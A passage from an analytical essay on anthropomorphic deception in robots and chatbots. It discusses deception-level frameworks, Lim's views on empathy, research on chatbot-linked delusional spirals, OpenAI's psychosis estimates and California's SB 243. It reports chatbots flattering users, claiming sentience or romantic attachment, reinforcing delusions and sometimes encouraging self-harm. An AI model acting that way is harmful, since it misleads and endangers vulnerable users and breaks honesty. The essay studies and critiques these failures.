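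Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its likely effects and do not think all of it is wrong. They accept evidence that robot pets can improve the well-being of vulnerable people, but worry that relatives may visit an elderly person less because the robot seems to be enough company. They also worry that people will give robots jobs that require an understanding the robots lack. A robot minding a child, for example, might not be able to tell whether the child has picked up scissors for a craft project or to poke into a toaster. They admit that some of the risks to children are speculative, because experiments to test them would be unethical.

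Their definition is broad. If a man decides that his vacuum cleaner loves him, he is deceived, though the manufacturer gave it no face, voice or name. A framework published in April 2026 handles this case better. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, distinguish what a machine claims about itself from what users attribute to it, and grade only the claims:

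- **Level 0:** the machine claims no human likeness, like an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner.
- **Level 1:** it has humanlike features but makes clear that it is a machine.
- **Level 2:** it presents itself as an agent with its own goals, and does not correct users who read more into this.
- **Level 3:** it claims emotions, beliefs, desires or a lasting self.

Babel and colleagues think Level 1 should be the norm. They would allow Level 3 only in rare cases, such as when a machine tells a suicidal person it will miss them while human help is on the way. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3, but if it adds that it is a robot and cannot love, it returns to Level 1. By this standard, a robot that followed Lim's 2014 advice to express feelings and preferences would usually be at Level 3.

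In their framework, which is a preliminary draft, Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate act but also count designs that mislead people unintentionally. The broader definition fits their purpose better, since they mainly address designers who add humanlike features without thinking about the effects.

### A low battery and a compliment

If a robot like MEI slows down and speaks sadly when its battery is low or its motors are hot, its owner could conclude that it needs charging, which is true, or that it is miserable, which nobody has good reason to believe. In Danaher's terms, there is no deception about the external state of the battery, and at most a superficial deception about misery. Lim had the first, useful interpretation in mind in 2016, when she suggested that a sluggish walk could replace a confusing panel of lights and beeps.

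A robot that says "I'm miserable" is at Level 3 whether its battery is full or nearly flat, but the remark helps its owner only if the battery is nearly flat. Plugging the robot in is harmless, but Sharkey and Sharkey warn that vulnerable people may become anxious about their robot companions, and someone with dementia might sit up all night with a robot that only needs a new battery.

An expression that tracks a real state can also mislead people if they misread it. A robot whose caregivers scolded it would show a low battery as something like anger, and a visitor might back away when it needs to be plugged in. The expression would be authentic by the castle standard, since the robot acquired it through experience, but it would still give the visitor a false impression.

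Taken literally, a chatbot's statement "I love your idea" is a Level 3 claim to an emotion, like the vacuum cleaner's. Many users will discount the emotion, because people say they love an idea when they only mean that it is good. Users are more likely to believe the praise. If the chatbot says the same about nearly every idea, they can't use its praise to judge their own, and a user with a bad business plan may put their savings into it.

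Danaher's defence of superficial state deception does not cover the praise, which is about the user's plan and not the chatbot's inner life. His article also describes an account by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell that fits the case well. They hold that a speaker deceives by breaking conversational norms to serve an ulterior purpose, and they include pandering, which is flattering an audience with no regard for the truth. Much of chatbot sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, would count as pandering if it serves such a purpose. Danaher notes that the purpose may belong to the company behind the machine. If a company tuned its chatbot's warmth to keep people talking and hid this from them, the case would start to resemble the robot with the concealed camera.

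A disclaimer helps less than the framework implies. Suppose the chatbot says, "I'm a program and can't love anything, but this is a brilliant idea." It has dropped to Level 1, but the user is no better informed about the plan. The disclaimer corrects a claim about the chatbot's feelings, which few people would have acted on, without correcting the praise for the plan, which could cost them money.

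The robot misleads people less than the chatbot in this comparison because its expression gives accurate information, not because it has a body. A chatbot could say "I love it" only about ideas it had assessed and found unusually good, and the phrase would then be informative even if the chatbot felt no love. A robot maker could set the sad voice to start at 80% charge to sell spare batteries, which would mislead owners about the battery. Those owners could check the battery meter, but the user with the business plan may not find out for a year whether the chatbot's praise was warranted.

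### Differences between observers

Whether a display fools anyone also depends on the person watching. In an EEG study that Lim recommended in 2025, Agnieszka Wykowska's group recorded participants' resting brain activity before they had seen a humanoid robot. Participants then looked at scenes of the robot in everyday situations and judged whether a mental or a mechanical explanation suited its behaviour better. Resting activity in the beta range differed between those who favoured mental explanations and those who favoured mechanical ones.

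Such differences would support Sharkey and Sharkey's focus on the person who may be deceived, because a designer who tested a sluggish robot only on engineers could easily miss the people who attribute a mood to it. But the study measured how people explain a robot's behaviour, and they can explain it in terms of feelings without believing that the robot has any, just as they can say that a car doesn't want to start without believing that it has desires.

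## Attachment and delusion in real use, and the duties Lim draws from them

In her February 2026 interview for CIFAR, Lim described two ways emotional machines can harm people. Someone may grow attached to a machine and come to rely on it, and an overly agreeable chatbot may reinforce a user's delusions. She spoke of attachment as an established risk but was more careful about delusion, saying only that ChatGPT "has been thought to cause" psychosis.

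### What "too much empathy" means

When Brooks asked how emotional intelligence differs from empathy in a machine, Lim said she thought ChatGPT had shown empathy "to the point of too much empathy", being so agreeable that people suspected it of causing delusions, hospitalisations and, in extreme cases, deaths. Her own definition of empathy was compassion that puts the human first. She warned that a machine could have high emotional intelligence without this compassion, which in humans is associated with manipulation or even psychopathy.

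As they stand, these statements are inconsistent. If empathy means putting the human first, a chatbot that encourages a delusion has too little empathy, not too much. Likewise, a doctor who agrees with a patient's belief that helicopters are following him is not putting the patient first.

The tension can be resolved if Lim used "empathy" in two senses. In "too much empathy" it seems to mean a warm and validating manner, and in her definition it means concern for what the person needs. Her complaint would then be that ChatGPT was warm whether or not that helped the user. The remedy depends on the sense, since "too much empathy" suggests making chatbots colder, while her definition suggests making them more willing to disagree. In a sample reply from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the chatbot disagrees warmly, telling a frightened user that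 it takes the fear seriously but that no aircraft can steal or insert anyone's thoughts.

Lim's comparison with manipulation is less convincing. A manipulator reads people well and wants something from them, but a chatbot can do harm by agreeing with whatever the user types, which takes little skill at reading emotion. If it fails to detect that a user who hasn't slept for two days is becoming manic, its emotional intelligence is poor.

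### Attachment and loss

Lim's example of attachment was Jibo, a companion robot that children had grown fond of. When the company went out of business, she said, "it was as if their robot died." She cited no study and didn't say how many children were affected. Still, the example shows that attachment can hurt people even when they aren't deceived, because a child can know that Jibo is a machine and still miss it. Telling children that it was a robot would not have helped, but a promise to keep it working if the company failed might have.

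The fear of losing a companion takes a much worse form in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studies the logs of 19 users who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. Participants repeatedly worried that someone would erase "their" conscious chatbot, and they devised rituals and coded messages to carry its personality from one session to the next. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wanted to kill people who worked there. The children were right that Jibo had stopped working, whereas this man's grief and desire for revenge depended on a false belief that the chatbot had been alive.

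On 5 November 2025, Lim quoted a claim that love often triggers a first psychotic episode, and minutes later she shared a talk about three people who fell in love with AI. The chat logs only partly support a link between infatuation and psychosis. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. But users' own delusional statements were only about 0.4 times as common as usual. Three messages are too few to tell whether falling in love makes someone more vulnerable over weeks.

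### Whether chatbots cause delusions

In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, describes three possible connections between heavy chatbot use and psychosis. The heavy use could be a symptom. Similarly, one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania. Chatbot use could also bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or make an illness start sooner or become worse in someone already predisposed to it.

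Sarma and his colleagues treated a patient whose case shows how hard these are to tell apart. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes her as a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, and asked it whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she urged it to use "magical realism energy" to unlock him.

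ChatGPT told her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and said: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with her brother.

This chatbot replied to her and encouraged her, unlike the televisions that patients sometimes believe are sending them messages. Pierre and colleagues conclude that it helped her delusions form. But she was also short of sleep, took a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, had a history of depression and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Nobody can know whether she would have become ill that night without the chatbot.

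Her second episode, three months later, offers a rough comparison. Her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted the stimulant, and she had slept little while travelling by air. She again believed she was in contact with her brother. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and these delusions arose largely without its encouragement. She had lost sleep and taken the stimulant before both episodes, so she could evidently become psychotic without a chatbot encouraging her. The first episode may have made the second more likely, though. Sarma's third possibility, that the chatbot worsened an existing vulnerability, seems to fit her best.

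Her case is also hard to explain by anthropomorphism, because she had worked with language models and understood the technology. Pierre and colleagues cite research in which people's trust in language models depended on how intelligent they thought the models were, not on how humanlike the models seemed. They suggest that "deification", or treating a chatbot as a superhuman intelligence, may be one risk factor. People could deify a chatbot even if it expressed no emotion.

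The 19 chat logs cover more people but still don't compare them with users who stayed well. Moore and colleagues had a language model label 391,562 messages for 28 kinds of behaviour. It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. In a sample the researchers checked, the labels matched the majority human judgement 77.9% of the time.

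Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures are less damning than they sound because they include reflective summaries, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said to show that it understands, as good therapists do. These summaries made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. It is more troubling that 37.5% of the messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

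Because the researchers sought out people who reported harm and excluded logs that showed no delusions, they cannot say whether these users received more flattery than people who talked to chatbots just as much and stayed well. They also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

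Participants sent 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and one participant died by suicide. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The replies that encouraged or facilitated it were dangerous whatever had caused the thoughts, so they were clear failures even without a comparison group.

In a follow-up, *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied how delusional content built up over time in the same logs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted much better than one in which users were the main driver. Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots' influence on users lasted longer. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation alone. But a user who is becoming manic over several nights will probably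 write more delusional messages as time passes, whatever the chatbot replies. UCSF and Stanford researchers plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could help show whether symptoms or heavy use came first.

### What the 560,000 figure can show

In another post of 5 November, Lim wrote that 560,000 ChatGPT users a week "are showing signs of psychosis or mania", and that about twice as many showed heightened emotional attachment. She linked to OpenAI's announcement and to a news item in the *BMJ*, O'Dowd's *ChatGPT* (2025). She didn't say ChatGPT had made these people ill.

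OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed "possible signs" of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened attachment. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. That makes about 560,000 people, or one user in 1,430, for psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million for attachment. Lim's figures are therefore right, but her post leaves out the word "possible".

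That word matters when a condition is rare. Suppose 240,000 of the 800 million users really have such signs and OpenAI's system detects them all. If it also wrongly flags four in every 10,000 other users, it adds about 320,000 people. The total is again 560,000, but most of the people flagged don't have the signs. These error rates are hypothetical, but OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. The system could also miss people who never mention their symptoms.

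Even a perfect count would not measure ChatGPT's effect, because any service with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic or manic, including people who were ill before they signed up. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have had symptoms without ChatGPT, or with a less agreeable version. OpenAI compared versions and estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. That figure measures the chatbot's behavior, so it doesn't show whether users were healthier as a result.

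### Sycophancy without warmth

A simulation can provide the comparison that the chat logs lack. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose she starts out 50% sure that vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger.

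An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. If she assumes the chatbot is impartial, each report of danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The first report raises her belief from 50% to 60%, and the second to about 69%. She is then more likely to voice that belief, so a sycophantic chatbot gives her more support for it. Her belief passes 99% once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12.

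Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as a user becoming at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and affected half of users when every reply was.

Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but did not end it. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can still choose to report the more alarming of its two pieces of evidence. At least one will point to danger 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas an impartial chatbot would report danger 40% of the time.

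Warning users that the chatbot may be sycophantic also helped. A warned user estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. Her risk was much lower, but it stayed above the impartial baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery became easy to detect and the risk declined. She was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than to one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to spot.

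The remaining risk is small for a perfect reasoner with accurate expectations about the range of chatbots she might meet. By a standard result in probability, she will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over that range. Real users reason less well, and even a much lower rate would affect many people on a service as large as ChatGPT.

Chandra and colleagues varied the amount of sycophancy and held everything else fixed, so they can attribute the extra spirals in their simulation to it. They showed that sycophancy can be enough to cause a spiral even when the user isn't foolish, but not how many real delusions begin this way. Their simulated user also has nobody else to ask, while a real one can talk to a friend or a doctor, at least until she withdraws from them.

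The simulated chatbot has no warmth and the user feels no attachment, so a false belief can evidently spiral without "too much empathy". In practice, warmth and agreement may be hard to separate. Moore and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them more sycophantic.

### The Simon Fraser project on emotional richness

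Stanley is planning a study at Simon Fraser of whether a chatbot's emotional richness briefly alters perception. Stanley writes that earlier research has focused on sycophancy and that little is known about the underlying mechanisms.

Lim is probably involved in the project, but this is unconfirmed. SFU's *Q&A with Cognitive Science Honours student Zoe Stanley* names Lim as the supervisor of Stanley's earlier project on emotional expression in chatbots, but Stanley calls the delusion study "my project". Lim reportedly planned to present the work in Munich in autumn 2026. The International Consortium on Hallucination Research scheduled a meeting there on models of hallucinations for 19–21 October, which would have been a suitable occasion, but Lim is not among the four keynote speakers listed in an early announcement. No results from the project seem to be public.

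If Stanley randomly assigns people to more and less emotional chatbots, she could show that emotional richness causes a change in perception. She would need to control for how much each chatbot agrees with users, since a warm one might have an effect only because it agrees more. She could do this by testing four chatbots: warm and agreeable, warm and candid, plain and agreeable, and plain and candid. Even a clear result would show only a brief change in perception, not a delusion, which is a belief that persists despite evidence against it.

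### What Lim asks of designers and policymakers

Lim wants machines to put the person first. She also told Brooks that AI systems should adapt to the people around them. This might protect a user if a chatbot adapts to signs of distress, but it may become sycophantic if it adapts to the user's opinions.

Some early evidence supports the second approach. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, had a language model imitate Reddit users in long conversations with three chatbots. Delusion-related language increased when the imitated users had posted often in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, but not when they came from forums on subjects like cooking. The increase was much smaller when the chatbots took account of a running score of such language. No real people took part, so the results describe how conversations drift and can't show what people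 come to believe.

Moore and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that general-purpose chatbots should not express romantic or platonic attachment or misrepresent themselves as sentient. The rule would forbid some of the expressions of feeling that Lim recommended for robots in 2014. She has not said publicly whether she would withdraw that advice for chatbots.

Lim thinks policy should establish "where the line is between entertainment and a health problem", but does not say where to draw it. OpenAI describes unhealthy reliance as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, which is a reasonable start. By that description, flirting with a chatbot for an hour before meeting friends is entertainment, but a person who stops sleeping and sees nobody has a health problem. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional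 spirals'* reports that Moore and colleagues similarly want lawmakers to treat chatbot alignment as a public-health issue.

European Union officials sometimes consulted Lim when she worked there, and she sees room for researchers to advise officials in Canada too. Her own contribution would be the brain study she has proposed. Brain recordings alone can't distinguish entertainment from illness, because a gripping film also changes brain activity. They would be more useful if a particular response predicted later harm, such as lost sleep or a stay in hospital.

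California has already legislated without such evidence. Its companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and must have a published protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

The disclosure rule matches Lim's 2017 view that people should know when they are dealing with a robot. It would have done little for the UCSF patient, who knew she was talking to a program. The law doesn't require a chatbot to challenge a delusion, or a company to plan for the children who will miss its robot if the company closes. From July 2027, operators must also report annually how often they referred users to crisis services, but a rise could mean either that more users are in distress or that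 chatbots are detecting distress better.
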